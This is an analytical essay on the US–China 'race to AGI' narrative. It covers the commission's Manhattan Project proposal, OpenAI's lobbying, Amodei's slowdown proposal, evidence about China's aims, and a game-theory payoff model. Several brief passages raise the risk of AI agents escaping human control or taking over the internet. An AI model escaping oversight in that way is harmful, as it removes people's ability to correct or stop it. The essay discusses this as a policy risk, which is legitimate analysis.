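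The US government also has some power to direct companies. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

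A Chinese laboratory could hardly do the same. Chinese companies bargain with officials, often successfully, as they did over the 2023 chatbot rules, but they do so in private and before officials decide. China's foreign investment law makes the result of a security review final, so Manus could not challenge the ban on its sale in court.

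## Is the United States in a race with China to AGI?

Americans often cite a race with China when they argue over AI policy, whether they want the US government to fund AI companies, leave them alone or slow them down. In this account, the two countries are competing to build AGI first, and the winner will gain a decisive advantage. The account combines claims about China's aims with claims about what AGI would do for whoever built it first, so even good evidence about China's aims can settle only part of the argument.

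### "A Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the narrative the basis for an official proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

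AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear government contracts. The defence secretary would assign a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's supply system, to items the project needed. Such a programme would meet several of the six tests for a national AGI project, because Congress would name AGI as the goal, concentrate public money on it and give it first claim on supplies. No published Chinese plan does all three.

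All 12 commissioners approved the report. In nearly 800 pages, it mentions AGI only a few times, each time in recommending that the United States build it, and it offers no evidence that China is trying to build it first. Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commissioners had received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a secret annex, so they may have known more than they published.

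But Michael Kuiken, who proposed the project, defended it without relying on secret evidence. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. He thought it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

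Some of those involved had something to gain. AI and cloud companies would have received the contracts, and Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the American military. The commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, told Axios that the DeepSeek news was "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

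### OpenAI's letter

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office its proposals for a national AI plan. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that America was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date presumably comes from the State Council's 2017 strategy, whose goal was leadership in AI, not AGI. Lehane's sentence makes America's progress toward AGI and China's 2030 goal sound like parts of the same race.

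He also described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Its only funder at the time was Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and nobody has shown that officials chose its research.

OpenAI wanted the federal government to protect AI companies from state laws, after state legislators introduced 781 AI bills that year. It also wanted support for data centres, more use of AI by government agencies, and a legal right to train models on copyrighted work. Without that right, Lehane warned, "the race for AI is effectively over". In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi considered the legal position defensible but objected to the suggestion that authoritarians would win unless OpenAI got the policies it wanted. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that both OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

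Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have also talked of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke criticise them in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025). They write that the wish to reach AGI before China reportedly helped to motivate the Biden administration's chip controls. The Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI and put more weight on selling American technology abroad, but it still described AI as a contest that one country must lose, which gave its officials a reason to regulate lightly.

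### Amodei's slowdown

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". If companies in democratic countries slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. By September he wanted a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to catch up. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

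Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that week that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements Amodei hoped to reach with China and other rivals. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that slowing down a little "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

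Amodei wanted China to cooperate, but he also wanted to keep it behind. He called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

Chinese officials and commentators reacted mostly to the restrictions. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and would gain if they were weaker. The company was also preparing to sell shares that month, though a real slowdown would have held back its own products too. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia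 Society, who wondered what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's computing power.

Other proposals from 2026 treat China more as a partner. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a limit on new data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, because self-improving AI needs much more computing power. A gigawatt limit would be crude, but inspectors could check it more easily than they could check how researchers used the chips.

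Donald Trump showed little interest in slowing down. Castillo and Chan report that he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

These speakers disagree about policy, but the argument for racing usually rests on four claims:

1. China aims at AGI.
2. The Chinese state drives the effort.
3. Being first gives a lasting advantage.
4. Therefore the United States must go faster.

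### China's aims and the state's role

Some good evidence supports the claim that China aims at AGI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu say they want AGI, a public institute in Beijing has pursued it since 2020, and the Five-Year Plan approves exploring paths to it. Johnson adds that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the opportunity in AI and "win the advantage". He describes the result as a contest between political systems.

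But Xi was talking about AI in general, and companies' ambitions are not necessarily the country's. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that China's leaders have not made it a national target. They conclude that the only race to AGI is between American companies. That conclusion was already too strong in September 2025, given what Liang had said about DeepSeek's purpose, and it is harder to defend now that Zhipu has raised billions to develop self-training models. Their description of the leadership has held up better, although they wrote it six months before the Five-Year Plan.

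The claim that the state drives the effort is weaker. State investment in DeepSeek suggests that Beijing values China's AI laboratories, but there is no public sign that officials have set a research goal for any private one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw "no signs" of a Manhattan-type project. They also thought that an April 2025 law promising private companies stronger rights might loosen state control. Beijing's travel limits on researchers and its ban on Meta's purchase of Manus have since made that prediction look doubtful.

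Some proponents of the race view think the argument about China's plans misses the point, because China is close enough behind the United States to be a rival whatever it intends. Chinese models were about half a year behind in 2026. VandeHei argues that if China caught up, it could put advanced AI to use faster than the United States. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and BloombergNEF expects it to add almost six times as much electricity generation as the United States over the next five years. If China did catch up, the American military would have to prepare for what it could do with advanced AI, even if its leaders had only wanted to improve manufacturing.

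China's position close behind the United States is a good reason to watch it, but a weaker reason to speed up, because China can learn from American progress. Part of China's progress may come from "distillation", in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Brookings notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported Chinese attempts to do this, and American security agencies accused Chinese developers of it again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. To the extent that Chinese companies copy American models, China's progress speeds up or slows down with America's. But Brookings also credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations, so they would not stop if American laboratories did.

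### Efficiency, adoption and robots

According to Brookings, China is running several AI races, and AGI is not the main one. In the race for efficiency, Chinese companies try to get more from each chip. Alibaba and Moonshot, for example, save memory by storing the numbers in a model with less precision, and Moonshot trains its model to work that way from the start. Cheaper models also help in the race for adoption. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap".

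The race to put AI into physical products covers cars, robots and phones. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps for the user. A company can do well in these markets without being first to AGI, and its rivals can do well too. Brookings warns that America's spending on data centres could pull its whole economy into a "giant, risky bet on AGI". It attributes China's different path partly to official policy and partly to American chip controls and a lack of money.

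Chinese commentators also see a contest, but often over something other than AGI. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng compares the American search for a sudden breakthrough to a Daoist quest for immortality. He thinks Americans fear that China will make the breakthrough first, and hope to win the whole strategic competition by making it themselves. He likens Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs. He doubts that the breakthrough will ever come, because AI may keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

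Di is a professor at Renmin University who often talks to officials, including those at the NDRC. He is no less competitive than the Americans he criticises. He wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to win over other countries, "even at a loss if necessary", and compares the plan to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. But he oversimplifies the contrast between the two countries. He attributes Chinese pragmatism to a lack of belief in gods, yet Eddie Wu gave speeches about superintelligence that same month. He also says that Chinese companies all choose open source, although Alibaba has since kept some models closed.

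If Di is right about what matters, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose much of the world market to cheaper Chinese products. OpenAI took that possibility seriously. In the same letter in which Lehane warned of losing the race, he wanted America to be "winning diffusion" by getting as many countries as possible to build on its technology.

### How long would a lead last?

The claim about lasting advantage depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development. With an ordinary technology, a country six months ahead usually stays about six months ahead or loses its lead. But if the leader's AI does most of the research on the next model, a six-month lead could grow until nobody can catch up. The leader might also use its AI to break into a rival's computers and slow the rival's work. Helberg made the broader argument to Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid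 technological change can often shift the balance of power.

History offers only modest support for the idea of a permanent lead. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one or take control of the world. AI knowledge has so far spread much faster. DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within months. However, neither bombs nor language models before 2026 could do much to design their successors, so these precedents are weak evidence about AI that can.

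Even a growing lead would not automatically turn into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the leader needs, how far ahead it must be and for how long, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a war. He also asks how China would react if it saw that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. A government that expected to become defenceless might attack its rival's data centres or threaten war, which would make the last stage of a race especially dangerous.

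Bauschard also doubts that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those other factors. Amodei shares this fear and has predicted that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. If such agents escaped control, it would hardly matter which country had built them.

Even if the other three claims are true, it doesn't follow that the United States must go faster. Washington could try to slow China instead, which is the purpose of the chip controls. It could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Amodei now suggests, or it could negotiate. Speeding up is the best choice only if the danger from China is greater than the danger from rushing and the alternatives wouldn't work.

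### Racing and holding back

A simple example shows how much depends on these judgements. Suppose each country can race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for the United States here is mutual restraint, because both countries then have time to make AI safe. The second best is racing alone, which gives the United States a lead but sacrifices some of that safety. It is worse if both countries race, and worst if the United States holds back while China races.

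Let *p* be the chance that China races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, while racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, which simplifies to 3 − *p*. Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is more than one third. If China has a 20% chance of racing, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8. At 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5.

Now suppose that a lasting lead is so valuable that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then better whatever China does, because 5 beats 4 if China holds back and 2 beats 0 if it races. China's intentions no longer matter to the American decision. Other changes move the threshold the opposite way:

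| Change to the first example | When racing is better for the United States |
|---|---|
| None | *p* is above one third |
| Being left behind is worth 1, not 0 | *p* is above one half |
| Both racing is worth 1, not 2 | *p* is above one half |
| Racing alone is worth 5, not 3 | Always |

Evidence about Chinese plans, budgets and laboratories bears only on *p*, which is mainly what Johnson, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are arguing about. Kuiken's argument for being the first mover is mostly about the value of a lead, so he could accept everything in the Wire China article and still want his project. Bauschard and Amodei also argue about payoffs, including how long a lead would last and how dangerous a race would be. These are partly questions of fact, but about AI rather than China. Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one is a value judgement that evidence about China's plans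 would not change.

The one-third threshold is a problem for critics of the race narrative. With the first set of numbers, an American who sees a 40% chance that China is racing should still race, despite thinking that China probably isn't. To recommend restraint, critics must either show that a Chinese race is quite unlikely or argue that being left behind would do less harm than proponents think.

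The threshold also depends on what counts as racing. If racing means a state crash programme, the public evidence suggests a low *p*. If it includes private companies that follow closely behind, *p* is already near 1, but then a score of 0 for being left behind is probably too low. A follower that partly depends on American advances would take longer to pull ahead, and the United States could speed up again before that happened.

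Real governments can also choose something between racing and holding back, and they can change course when they see what the other side is doing. Amodei's plan makes sense as an attempt to change the payoffs. Chip controls would slow any Chinese race, making it safer for the United States to hold back, and a speed limit would require each country to give up less than a complete halt would. But the controls also make Chinese leaders less willing to agree to the speed limit.

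### Can the race narrative make itself true?

Suppose China's leaders face the same payoffs as the Americans in the first example. If each government expects the other to hold back, both will hold back and each gets 4. If each expects the other to race, both will race and each gets 2, even though neither wanted to. A false belief that the other side is racing can become true, because each government's preparations look like proof to the other.

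If racing alone is worth 5 to both countries, better information won't help. Both would race even if they trusted each other's statements completely, although both would prefer mutual restraint. They would need an agreement with inspections and penalties that made cheating unprofitable.

Chinese policy has reacted to American moves before. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's "Sputnik moment". The State Council published its AI strategy two months after the 2017 match. ChatGPT's release led Chinese officials to soften their AI rules, and American chip controls made them much more determined to have a domestic chip industry. In June 2026 Washington barred foreigners from using two American models, and the next month Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's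 best models. The timing suggests a response, though no official is known to have linked the two.

These reactions were to American products and restrictions, not to speeches about a race. Beijing responded mostly by supporting companies and chips and tightening security. No known evidence connects the commission's Manhattan Project proposal to any Chinese decision. Sixteen months after the proposal, officials were only instructed to "explore" general AI in the Five-Year Plan, and in September 2026 Xi discussed AI safety with Trump less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. So far the race narrative does not seem to have pushed China into a crash programme, although officials in Beijing may have gone further in private discussions than the public record shows.

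An American crash programme would be more likely than speeches to provoke a Chinese one. Stan reports that Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, said after Amodei's essay that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". He was criticising the American view, but Chinese leaders could apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek.

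### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1960 election campaign. By late 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had found that the gap was in America's favour. The Soviet Union had perhaps four of these missiles, and the United States had dozens.

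The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets might have built many of them anyway, but the American build-up gave their leaders a good reason to hurry.

Critics see a similar mistake in talk of a race to AGI. In November 2024 Lehane warned an audience in Washington of a "compute gap", although American companies owned most of the world's AI chips. The comparison is limited, because Soviet leaders encouraged the American mistake by boasting about their missiles, whereas Chinese leaders have made no such boasts about AGI. The Soviet Union was also a nuclear rival with a missile programme, so the Americans misjudged its numbers and timing but not its basic aim. Critics of the AGI race make the larger claim that the Chinese state does not aim to build AGI at all.

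The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for racing a rival who isn't really in the race. American scientists had feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 investigators in Strasbourg had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued because by then it had money, staff and other uses.

American intelligence has also underestimated a rival's progress. In July 1949, analysts thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Cases like this support Kuiken's advice to expect surprises from China.

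If the United States races against a China that isn't racing, it could spend too little time on safety, waste money on data centres and lose a chance to cooperate, and it might provoke China into racing. Most of these losses are recoverable, but losing control of an AI probably isn't. If the United States holds back while China races, it could face a stronger authoritarian rival. How bad that would be depends on how soon Americans noticed and whether they could still catch up. The United States currently has several times as much computing power as China, which gives it some room to correct a mistake, unless self-improving AI makes a lead of a few months permanent.

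A Chinese breakthrough in AI would be harder for the United States to detect in time than missiles were. Satellites can photograph a very large data centre, but a better training method can fit on a laptop, and a Chinese laboratory that found one could make rapid progress before anyone in Washington knew about it.
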